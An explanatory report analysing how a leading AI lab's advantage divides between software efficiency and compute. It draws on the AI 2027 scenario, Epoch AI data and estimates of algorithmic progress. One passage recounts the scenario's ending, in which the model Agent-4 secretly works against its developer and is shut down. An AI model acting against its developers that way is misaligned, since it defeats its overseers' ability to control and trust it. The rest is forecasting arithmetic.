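# Algorithmic Speedups and Compute Advantages as Sources of a Leading AI Lab's Edge

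## What a lead in effective compute consists of

The companies, or labs, that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, compete with two main inputs, compute and software. Compute is the computing power of the chips on which a lab trains and runs its models. Software here means the algorithms and data that turn compute into a capable model. A lab can be ahead because it has more chips, gets more out of each chip, or both.

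It matters whether a lead in effective compute comes from better algorithms or more chips. A rival can copy or rediscover an algorithm, but it has to buy or rent chips, and their supply depends on factories and data centres that take years to build. Software can also improve faster than hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a lab can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, while better hardware has to wait for manufacturing and construction. AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. A lab that automates its own research might therefore find better algorithms faster than human researchers elsewhere could. Whether a rival with more chips could still keep up depends on how much of the leader's edge comes from algorithms and how much computing power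 the search for algorithms uses.

The best-known forecast of such a race is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads the field. During 2027 its AI systems take over coding and then the rest of AI research, and by the end of the year they are far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The team forecast software and hardware separately. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) has automated research speed up software and assumes no growth in training compute, while *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) has the leading company's compute grow 3.4x a year. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland recalls that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024. He attributes this real lead behind OpenBrain's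 fictional one mostly to a head start in using much more compute than anyone else, although a reader of the scenario could easily conclude that OpenBrain leads because its research is faster.

### Three uses of compute

A lab divides its chips among training, experiments and inference. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to test ideas outside final training runs. Inference compute runs finished models, either for customers or as automated researchers inside the lab. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes the three but models automated research using only inference compute, so it leaves open whether a shortage of training or experiment compute would slow research. The usual unit for a lab's total stock of chips is the H100-equivalent,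 the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

Final training runs take a small part of that stock. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and half to inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. If the same proportion held in 2025, only about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute that year trained released models. That figure is rough, because Denain and Wu measured spending rather than computation, and experiments leave chips idle more often than training runs do. Still, the small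 share makes a lab's stock of chips a poor guide to its training compute, since two labs with equal stocks can train models of quite different sizes.

### Effective compute

Software progress means improvements in algorithms and data that give more capability from the same compute. Many researchers call it algorithmic progress. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as separate drivers of AI progress, but Kokotajlo and Lifland count data as part of software because better data, like a better algorithm, lets a lab reach a given capability with less compute.

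Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains the measurement with a graph. Plot a model's capability against its training compute and the result is a rising line. A new technique, say a better way of filtering training data, shifts the line to the left, so that the same capability now takes less compute. The size of the shift, as a factor, is the efficiency gain. Multiplying that gain by the training compute gives effective compute:

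E = A × C

Effective compute is A × C, where C is training compute and A is software efficiency relative to a fixed older algorithm, for which A equals 1. If a lab trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP using software four times as efficient as the older algorithm, its effective compute is 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, because the older algorithm would need that many operations for the same result.

Nobody observes A directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens it to total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by labour and capital. Software progress is similarly the gain in capability not explained by training compute. Any error in the estimate of a model's compute, or in the benchmark used to measure its capability, therefore becomes part of the estimate of A.

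Some writers use "effective compute" in another sense. Tadepalli multiplies the stock of inference chips by their efficiency at research to get the number of human researchers the chips could replace. The two quantities can change by different amounts, since a technique that halves the compute needed to run a model may not reduce the compute needed to train it. Lifland, speaking to AXRP, uses the training sense.

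### Splitting a lead in two

Write L for the leader and F for a follower. The leader's advantage is then

E_L / E_F = (A_L / A_F) × (C_L / C_F)

The first ratio on the right is the software part of the lead, and the second is the compute part. If the leader's software is 2x as efficient as the follower's and its training compute is 1.5x as large, its effective compute is 3x the follower's.

How much of the 3x comes from software? Plain subtraction gives no stable answer. Starting from the follower's position and adding the better software first, effective compute goes from 1 to 2, and the extra compute then takes it from 2 to 3, so each seems to contribute half. Adding the compute first, the steps run from 1 to 1.5 and from 1.5 to 3, and software seems to contribute three quarters. Logarithms remove the dependence on order, because they turn the product into a sum:

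ln 3 = ln 2 + ln 1.5, or 1.099 = 0.693 + 0.405 (rounded)

Measured in logarithms, software accounts for 0.693 of 1.099, or about 63% of the lead, and compute for the other 37%. The logarithm is also the natural scale for capability. Lifland and colleagues plot their projections of what AI systems will be able to do against the logarithm of effective compute, so that each tenfold increase counts as an equal step.

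The compute half of the example resembles a real case. By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic had 1.19 million, a ratio of about 1.5. (The uncertainty ranges overlap, and the figures cover all uses of compute, not just training.) The software half is an assumption. Labs do not publish the efficiency of their algorithms, and outside researchers have little evidence about it. Epoch AI concedes that one of the statistical studies behind the usual estimates made the "clearly false" assumption that software quality was the same at every lab at any given date. Such a study can estimate how fast software improves across the industry, but it can't measure the software part of a lab's lead because it assumes that part is zero.

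A and C are not fully independent, because some algorithms are scale-dependent, meaning that their advantage over their predecessors grows with training compute. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with small LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3x as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26x as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

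Suppose the leader in the example had an algorithm whose advantage grew at that rate and was 2x at the follower's scale. At the leader's scale, the advantage would be about 2.4x, making the whole lead about 3.6x instead of 3x. On a log scale, about 13% of that lead would come from the interaction between software and compute. If the leader had ten times the follower's compute, the algorithm's advantage would be 2.6 times as large at the leader's scale as at the follower's. The Transformer is an extreme case, however, and these experiments were far smaller than any commercial training run. Most of the other innovations in the study helped about equally at every scale. The simple split should therefore be a fair approximation for labs of similar size, but a less accurate one when one lab has many times the other's compute.

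### From a factor to months

People more often state a lead in months. The conversion needs a growth rate: divide the logarithm of the lead by the logarithm of yearly growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in training compute at 4.5x a year and in algorithmic efficiency at around 3x, and growth in effective compute at 10x a year or more. At 10x, a 3x lead is worth

12 × ln 3 / ln 10 = 5.7 months

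or just under six months, with about 3.6 months from software and 2.1 from compute. At 13.5x, the plain product of the two rates, the same lead would shrink to 5.1 months.

A lead in months can also mean two things, as the blogger scaling01 observes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. The two gaps are equal while both labs grow at the same steady rate. They differ once one lab speeds up, because the backward-looking gap depends on the leader's growth and the forward-looking gap depends on the follower's.

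### Growth and lead

Automated research can account for much of a lab's growth but almost none of its lead. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure the effect of automation with a progress multiplier, the number of times faster software progress is with AI assistance than without it. If a lab makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5.

Suppose that, without AI assistance, software efficiency at the two labs in the example grows 3x a year and compute grows 3.4x. Effective compute then grows about 10x a year at both. If both labs have a progress multiplier of 2, each makes two years of software progress in one, so its software improves 9x and its effective compute grows about 31x. AI assistance supplies roughly a third of that growth on a log scale. But the leader's software is still 2x as efficient as the follower's, and its lead in effective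 compute is still 3x. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about efficiency tricks: if both sides benefit equally, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Measured in time, the lead shrinks from 5.7 months to 3.9, because the follower now reaches the leader's current level sooner.

The factor changes only if the two multipliers differ. The table shows the labs over one year, with the leader starting 3x ahead.

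| Progress multiplier (leader / follower) | Leader's growth over the year | Lead at the end | Software's share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 10x | 3x | 63% |
| 2 / 2 | 31x | 3x | 63% |
| 2 / 1.5 | 31x | 5.2x | 75% |
| 2 / 1 | 31x | 9x | 82% |

In the bottom row, the two ways of counting months give different leads. The leader passed the follower's current position 7.7 months ago, but the follower, at its slower pace, needs 11.4 months to reach the leader's. The arithmetic holds the multipliers fixed for the year and leaves out diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more research than the last. The lower rows therefore probably overstate how fast a lead would grow. Lifland told AXRP that the original AI 2027 timelines model also left out diminishing returns, and that this was a mistake.

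A lead that is entirely in software may still come partly from having more chips, because experiments and automated researchers both run on compute. The ratio A_L / A_F measures the gap between two labs' software, regardless of what produced it. Epoch AI expects that within a few years the labs with the most compute may be able to speed up their research more than their competitors can, simply by running more copies of the best AI systems, and that the gap in capability could then widen even if the gap in compute stays the same. The split would count that gain as software, even though the extra chips produced it.

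## How AI 2027 treats software speedups and hardware growth

AI 2027 forecasts software and hardware separately, which keeps the arithmetic simple but hides some of the benefit of new chips to software research. In the forecast, the leader also has more compute than any rival, so it is a poor guide to cases where a follower has more.

### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland define the progress multiplier as the number of weeks of unassisted research that match one week of research with AI. They compare two versions of the leading company, one that uses post-2024 AI systems to speed up its algorithmic research and one that cannot. They suggest limiting growth in each version's computing capacity and largest training run to about 1%, so that each can test new algorithms but gains almost nothing from scale.

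Without AI assistance, the company can still run experiments on AI models and use them to generate training data, but it can't have them choose, design or code the experiments. With or without that assistance, it has to wait for experiments to finish, so the multiplier can be far smaller than the speedup in any one task. In March 2027 of the scenario, OpenBrain's AI systems do the work of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each running 30 times as fast, yet the company's algorithmic progress is only 4 times as fast as it would be without them.

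A multiplier measures the speed of progress relative to human research, and a high one need not last. AI 2027 gives the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only 5 to 10 times. After a few weeks, the AI researchers would reach the limits that humans would have reached after 5 to 10 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland assign a multiplier to each of four milestones, based on surveys of researchers and on their own judgment. The table also shows their median estimate of how long human researchers would need to reach the next milestone without AI assistance or new chips, and how long that step takes in their simulation.

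| Milestone | What the AI can do | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of no gap) | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, on the same terms | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
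| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | – | – |

The team's other documents give slightly different multipliers. The short summary of AI 2027 uses 4 for the superhuman coder, and Dean uses 50 for the third quarter of 2027, when the superhuman AI researcher arrives.

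### Takeoff on fixed hardware

The simulation divides each human-only time by the multiplier, which rises exponentially from one milestone's value to the next. Take the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. Humans would need 19 years, and the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way, so the step takes

(19 / 25) × (1 − 1/10) / ln 10 = 0.30 years

or about three and a half months. That matches the simulated median. The whole sequence from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year at the median, from March 2027 to April 2028, although the 80% range for the final date runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100. In the scenario it takes nine months. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment.

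AI 2027 accounts for diminishing returns in the human-only times, which lengthen from 4 years to 19 and then 95. Lifland told AXRP that the team could simply divide these times by the multiplier because the multiplier compares humans and AI at the same stage of research, with the same discoveries still to make.

The simulation holds training and experiment compute fixed from the point when OpenBrain has its superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland list increases in both among the important dynamics they lacked time to model. For training compute, the simplification is less drastic than it sounds, because after that point OpenBrain rarely retrains a model from scratch and mostly keeps training the one it has.

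If anything, leaving out new chips probably makes the simulated takeoff too slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that some hardware growth would make it even more likely that superhuman coders lead to superintelligence within a year. Only the takeoff forecast leaves out this growth. The team's separate forecast of when the superhuman coder arrives includes compute growth, and their December 2025 model also allows for it after the coder arrives.

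### The hardware schedule

Dean starts from the world's stock of AI chips, which he expects to grow 2.25x a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Better chips contribute 1.35x a year and higher production 1.65x. Factories could make many more of the basic chips, but production is limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor, and of advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor.

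The leading company's share of the stock also rises, from about 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027, or roughly 1.5x a year. Together the two trends multiply the leader's compute by 3.4 each year, and by about 40 over the three years.

In AI 2027, automated research speeds up hardware at only one point. Dean expects AI to help design specialised chips in 2027, which raises the efficiency of that year's average chip to 2.4x that of an H100. This is about 9% higher than the 2.2x implied by the existing trend. In the same year, the multiplier on software rises from 4 to 2,000.

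Training compute doesn't closely follow the stock of chips. The scenario's Agent-0 model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train and is ready in May 2025. Agent-1 takes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and Agent-2, which finishes its main training in March 2027, takes 2 × 10²⁸. Training runs grow 20-fold in those 22 months, or about 5x a year. After that, OpenBrain starts no more giant runs. Agent-3 and Agent-4 each add about 10²⁸ FLOP of further training, so the total only doubles between March and December 2027.

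The new chips go mostly to research. Dean divides the leader's compute as follows, with averages for each period.

| | 2024 | 2026 | First quarter of 2027 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
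| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The shares and totals imply that compute for training runs grows 30-fold, from 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 3 million at the end of 2027. Compute for experiments grows about 500-fold over the same period, from 10,000 to more than 5 million. Dean gives experiments so much compute because he expects them to become the bottleneck once AI does the research work. For the same reason, he caps the share for running AI researchers at 6%. With a larger share, OpenBrain would have plenty of researchers but too little compute to test their ideas.

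These figures fit badly with the takeoff simulation. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, OpenBrain's experiment compute rises more than fivefold in Dean's table but does not rise in the simulation. Any better algorithms from the extra experiments would count as software progress.

The usage shares are also the weakest part of the schedule. Dean calls them a best guess, while he describes his projections of chip production and distribution as informed but uncertain. His shares for 2024 look doubtful. They assign about 60% of OpenAI's research compute to training runs and 6% to experiments, whereas Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models used under a tenth. The categories differ, since Dean includes training for models that OpenAI had not released. Even so, experiments may well have used more than 4% of the company's compute in 2024, in which case their compute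 would grow less than 500-fold by 2027.

### Software's share of the leader's growth

Putting the two tracks together shows how much of the leader's growth comes from software. Write m for the progress multiplier and S for baseline software growth, the yearly gain in software efficiency without AI assistance. Over a year, software adds m × ln S to the logarithm of effective compute, and a 3.4x increase in training compute adds ln 3.4. Software's share is then

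m ln S / (m ln S + ln 3.4)

With a baseline of 3x and a multiplier of 5, software contributes 5.49 and compute 1.22, so software accounts for 82% of the growth. The table also gives the shares for a baseline of 10x, because estimates of baseline growth vary widely. The last column shows the overall acceleration, which is how many times faster effective compute grows with AI assistance than without it.

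| Progress multiplier | Software's share, 3x baseline | Software's share, 10x baseline | Overall acceleration, 3x baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 65% | 1x |
| 2 | 64% | 79% | 1.5x |
| 5 | 82% | 90% | 2.9x |
| 25 | 96% | 98% | 12x |

AI 2027 makes a similar calculation for June 2027, when OpenBrain's multiplier on software progress reaches 10. It puts the speedup in total progress at about 5x, because software used to supply about half of progress and compute is still growing at its normal speed. With a 3x baseline, the formula gives 5.3x. Reading the multiplier as the speedup in total AI progress would therefore overestimate it by about a factor of two.

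These shares assume that the leader's training compute grows 3.4x, as its chips do. In the scenario's own figures, total training compute only doubles from March to December 2027, which would raise software's share of the growth from 82% to 86% at a multiplier of 5. The choice of growth figure matters little at high multipliers. In the takeoff simulation, software's share is 100% by construction.

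How long a multiplier lasts matters much more. If software efficiency normally triples each year, a full year at a multiplier of 25 would improve it by a factor of 3²⁵, or about 850 billion. Diminishing returns would set in long before that, and OpenBrain's multiplier stays near 25 for only about a month. The percentages are best read as describing the leader's growth at one moment, not its lead.

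### One baseline for every company

Kokotajlo and Lifland's method allows separate multipliers for comparing a leader with a follower, but it leaves out the follower's own resources. Each company's multiplier compares research with and without AI assistance. Both cases assume OpenBrain's staff and compute, projected forward from past trends, and the assisted case adds that company's AI systems. A follower's multiplier thus measures how much its AI would speed up research at OpenBrain.

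Suppose a follower has a superhuman coder as good as OpenBrain's and twice as many chips. It could run twice as many experiments and automated researchers, but its multiplier would be 5, the same as OpenBrain's. The multiplier would still be 5 if the follower had a tenth of OpenBrain's chips. How fast the follower's software improves also depends on how fast it would improve without AI, given the follower's own researchers and chips. The forecast gives that baseline rate only for OpenBrain.

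Kokotajlo and Lifland chose a common baseline for practical reasons. If each company's own staff set the baseline, a company could raise its multiplier by firing the researchers its AI had replaced. New chips would also raise it, because AI researchers can make better use of large amounts of compute than human researchers can. They call their definition the "least bad solution" they found and invite other suggestions.

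A follower with equally good AI and more compute than the leader would get a larger speedup in practice, but the comparison leaves out that advantage because it uses a common baseline.

### Compute among the rivals

The forecast contains no such follower in 2027. A follower's compute edge, K, is its compute divided by the leader's, and a follower is compute-rich when K is above 1. Dean treats OpenAI as the leader for the purpose of illustration and projects how much of the world's AI compute each company will use. For Google, Meta and China he counts only the part that goes to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. His figures imply these values of K:

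| | Share of world AI compute, end of 2024 | K, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | K, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (leader) | 5% | – | 20% | – |
| Google's AGI effort | 6% | 1.2 | 16% | 0.8 |
| xAI | 2% | 0.4 | 12% | 0.6 |
| China's AGI effort | 2–3% | 0.4–0.6 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Anthropic | 4% | 0.8 | 11% | 0.55 |
| Meta's AGI effort | 4% | 0.8 | 6% | 0.3 |

In Dean's starting figures, Google trails OpenAI but already uses slightly more compute for AGI work. This estimate is rough because it rests on his guess that Google used about 30% of its AI chips for that work. All of Google's AI chips together made up 21% of the world total, about four times what OpenAI used. Dean expects Google to put 90% of its chips into AGI work by the end of 2027, but he still expects OpenAI to overtake it in compute, because Microsoft and others build data centres for OpenAI faster than Google builds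 its own.

Dean projects that compute will concentrate in one company because a lead reinforces itself. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for chips, and automated research adds to the advantage. The leader's large share of compute is therefore partly a result of its lead. Dean considers this concentration one of the more uncertain parts of the projection and adds that the figures for the leading company could describe any of the top one to three companies.

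Lifland has since come to doubt that there will be a single clear leader, and told AXRP that the race now looks more likely to be close. He said that if the team could have guessed that compute would not be very concentrated, they should also have been able to guess that the race would be close. This reasoning assumes that compute is a good guide to who leads. A lab that had a lot of compute but still trailed would test that assumption.

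A follower with somewhat fewer chips than the leader could still keep up in research by giving experiments a larger share of them. With K at 0.8, Google could match OpenAI's experiment compute at the end of 2027 by using 44% of its chips for experiments instead of 35%, which would leave fewer for training or for customers. With K at 0.3, a follower could not match it even by using all its chips for experiments.

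The scenario text closely follows one rival, a fictional Chinese company called DeepCent. In mid-2026 of AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. Nearly half of that is used by a group of companies led by DeepCent, which is about six months behind OpenBrain. By August 2027, China's share has fallen to 10%, but DeepCent uses almost all of it. OpenBrain has 20%, so K is about 0.5. DeepCent is then only two months behind, in large part because Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February.

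With half of OpenBrain's chips, DeepCent moves at half its pace that August, "mainly due to the compute deficit". The scenario's other figures don't fit a simple rule that half the chips give half the pace. DeepCent's AI has a multiplier of 10 and OpenBrain's has 25. Under the common baseline, both numbers assume OpenBrain's chips, so the weaker AI alone would hold DeepCent to 40% of OpenBrain's software pace, and its shortage of chips would slow it further. The team may have used the multiplier more loosely in the story and let DeepCent's figure include the shortage. Either way, the half-speed figure is weak evidence of how much chips affect a lab's pace.

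In August 2027, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute and its American competitors together have 50%. These competitors are further behind OpenBrain than DeepCent is, and the systems they release in July come close to what OpenBrain had in January. Since they work separately, their combined compute does not help any one of them catch up.

### The ending in which OpenBrain gets its rivals' chips

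In one of the scenario's two endings, the US government pools American compute. OpenBrain discovers that its best model, Agent-4, is working against it. The company shuts the model down and builds a safer but weaker one, Safer-1, with a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's shrinking lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five leading American rivals. The rivals sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The remaining American compute is too scattered, or too hard to secure, to be useful.

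By December 2027 OpenBrain and DeepCent have AI of similar capability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute. This is the closest the scenario comes to a compute-rich follower, though OpenBrain starts level with its rival. Compute decides the outcome in the scenario. AI 2027 argues that brilliant human researchers could once make up for a shortage of chips with better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its V3 model, but that a lab with fewer chips can no longer count on better researchers once AI does all the research in both countries. In February 2028 OpenBrain "slowly gains a lead", with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150.

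If that argument is right, it should apply to a follower too. A lab that was behind but had several times the leader's chips could expect to catch up once both labs had automated their research, provided its AI was good enough to use the extra chips. The scenario includes no such case, and it doesn't isolate the effect of a fivefold compute advantage. American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow DeepCent by about 25% during the same months, and DeepCent's multiplier in February is 25% below OpenBrain's.

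## How much of past progress came from algorithms and how much from compute

AI 2027 assumes that algorithms supplied about half of AI progress before AI systems began to speed up research. Published measurements are consistent with a share from about a quarter to about three quarters. They disagree partly because the data are poor, and partly because some algorithms help only with more compute, so their gains can't be cleanly divided between the two.

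### Reading a gain off a scaling curve

To measure an efficiency gain, researchers need a scaling curve for the older method. They make one by training models of several sizes and fitting a line to their performance against training compute. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure efficiency gains roughly as follows. The numbers in his example are made up.

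1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a better one, with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
2. Its researchers extend the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms until it reaches the performance of the 2026 model.
3. They read off the compute at that point, say 10²⁶ FLOP.
4. They divide it by the compute that the 2026 model actually used. The gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3x.

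The company's effective compute grew 10x that year. More compute contributed 3x and better software contributed 3.3x, so software accounted for 52% of the growth on a log scale.

Outsiders can't measure algorithmic progress from the best models' scaling curves, because companies rarely publish them. Epoch AI describes two substitutes. The simpler is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a trend line to those models. The line may rest on very few models, which can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

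The alternative is to fit a single statistical model of capability, compute and release date to many systems. This uses more of the data, but it can lead researchers to attribute gains to the wrong cause, since labs with a lot of compute often have good algorithms too. Parker Whitfill argued that this problem could have made Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress as much as nine times too fast.

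Training old and new methods side by side avoids both problems. So far, researchers outside the companies have done this only with a tiny fraction of the compute used for a commercial model.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Much later work starts from Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, for which Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's summary, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is 2.7x a year, which people usually round to 3x. Over the whole period, software efficiency grew about 22,000x and training compute about 10 million x. Software therefore accounted for 38% of the combined growth, measured in orders of magnitude.

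Newer estimates are mostly higher, but they vary with the method even with the same data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models on a common capability scale and estimates 6x a year. A simpler regression gave 20x, and a search for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gave about 10x.

The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Aaron Scher drew a separate line for each level of capability and took a weighted average of the slopes, which gave 60x, though the median was only 16x. Scher was measuring catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to do something that an earlier model could already do. Part of that fall can come from training small models on the output of larger ones. As Epoch AI points out, this lets models reach old capabilities with less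 compute but doesn't give the leading lab any new ones.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measures progress by the price of running models. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, the researchers looked only at open models, where competition among hosts limits profits, and divided out the falling cost of hardware. That left an algorithmic improvement of a factor of about 3 a year.

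For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public dataset from successive years between 2019 and 2025 and trained new models on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They found that efficiency improved only 1.57x a year. Their models were too small to show gains that appear only at larger scale, and they tested only pretraining, the first stage of training.

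*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, a far higher share than any other estimate. The paper fits a regression to 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with separate terms for compute, release period and developer. Its estimate of software progress shared across developers is typical, at 7.5x between early 2023 and late 2024, or around 3.5x a year. That is much smaller than the growth it finds in compute, which rose nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of the first period and the best of the last.

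That comparison runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5. GPT-4 was already available when Meta released Llama 2, so the starting point was well behind the frontier. The 5,000-fold rise therefore overstates how fast leading labs increased their compute. If training compute had grown 4.5x a year, as it did across the industry, the same 7.5x gain from software would put software's share at about 45%.

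The table applies the same assumed growth in compute, 4.5x, to all the estimates to make them easier to compare. The ranges are still not strictly comparable, because researchers chose different confidence levels.

| Estimate | Method | Software gain per year | Range given | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model, 231 models | 3x | 1.5–64x (updated data) | 42% |
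| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Statistical model, combined benchmarks | 6x | 2–50x | 54% |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each capability level | 60x (median 16x) | 2–200x | 73% (65%) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of open models | 3x | 1.5–6.8x | 42% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression, 809 models | About 3.5x | – | 45% |
| Patel and Han | Retraining at small scale | 1.6x | 1.5–1.65x | 23% |
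| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ho's best guess from all the evidence | 10x | 2–50x | 60% |

Several well-known figures fall close together, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, the 3x from prices, and a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These figures imply that compute needs halve every six to eight months. But the first is about training a model and the second is about running one, so they could easily have differed.

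Ho's best guess is higher than most of the measurements because those measurements largely miss post-training, the later stages in which a lab teaches a model to reason or follow instructions. On some benchmarks, the gains from early reasoning models matched those from roughly a tenfold increase in training compute. Labs publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend.

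### What forecasters assume

Most forecasters put software's share of progress near the middle of the range. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), assume half, as AI 2027 does. Eli Lifland, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates 6.3x a year for software and 4.5x for compute, which makes software's share 55%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range, with 2–6x a year for algorithms and about 5x for compute, which puts software's share between 30% and 53%.

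Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a higher estimate in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), attributing about two thirds of progress to algorithms. If training compute grows 4.5x a year, his estimate implies software growth of about 20x a year. That is well above most of the measurements, although the widest of their ranges include it.

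Whether software accounted for half or two thirds of past progress makes little difference to a forecast of total progress. If automation doubled the speed of software research, overall progress would be 1.5x as fast under the first assumption and 1.67x under the second. A more serious problem is that both estimates assume software would have improved just as much without the growth in compute.

### Two changes behind most of the gains

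In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which inventions made up the 22,000x. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.

Most of the individual changes made little difference. A newer activation function, the formula that sets a unit's output, gave a 1.17x gain. A newer way of encoding each word's position in a text gave 1.44x. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps numbers inside the network in a manageable range, gave 1.87x. Changes to the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05x.

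The gains also overlapped. When the researchers reverted four parts at once, efficiency fell by only 1.33x, not the roughly 3.5x predicted by multiplying their separate effects. They found that papers introducing a technique tend to report larger gains from it than later papers that use it for comparison. Even allowing for better data and other changes they could not test, they accounted for a gain of less than 100x at this scale. Epoch AI's total is at least 220 times as large.

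To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size and compared their scaling curves. They measured how far each model's loss, its error in predicting text, was above a floor that no model can beat. Each tenfold increase in compute cut this excess loss by about 14% for LSTMs and 19% for Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. Reverting the four smaller refinements barely changed the slope of the curve, so the researchers treat them as scale-independent.

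The other large change was in how to divide training compute between a bigger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that data should grow about as fast as the model, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this rebalancing from DeepMind's published formula rather than from experiments. They found a gain of about 1.2x at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18x at 10²⁴.

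Extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the researchers' figure for the compute frontier in 2023, the reconstruction looks like this:

| Change | Gain | Share of the gain, log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360x | 100% |

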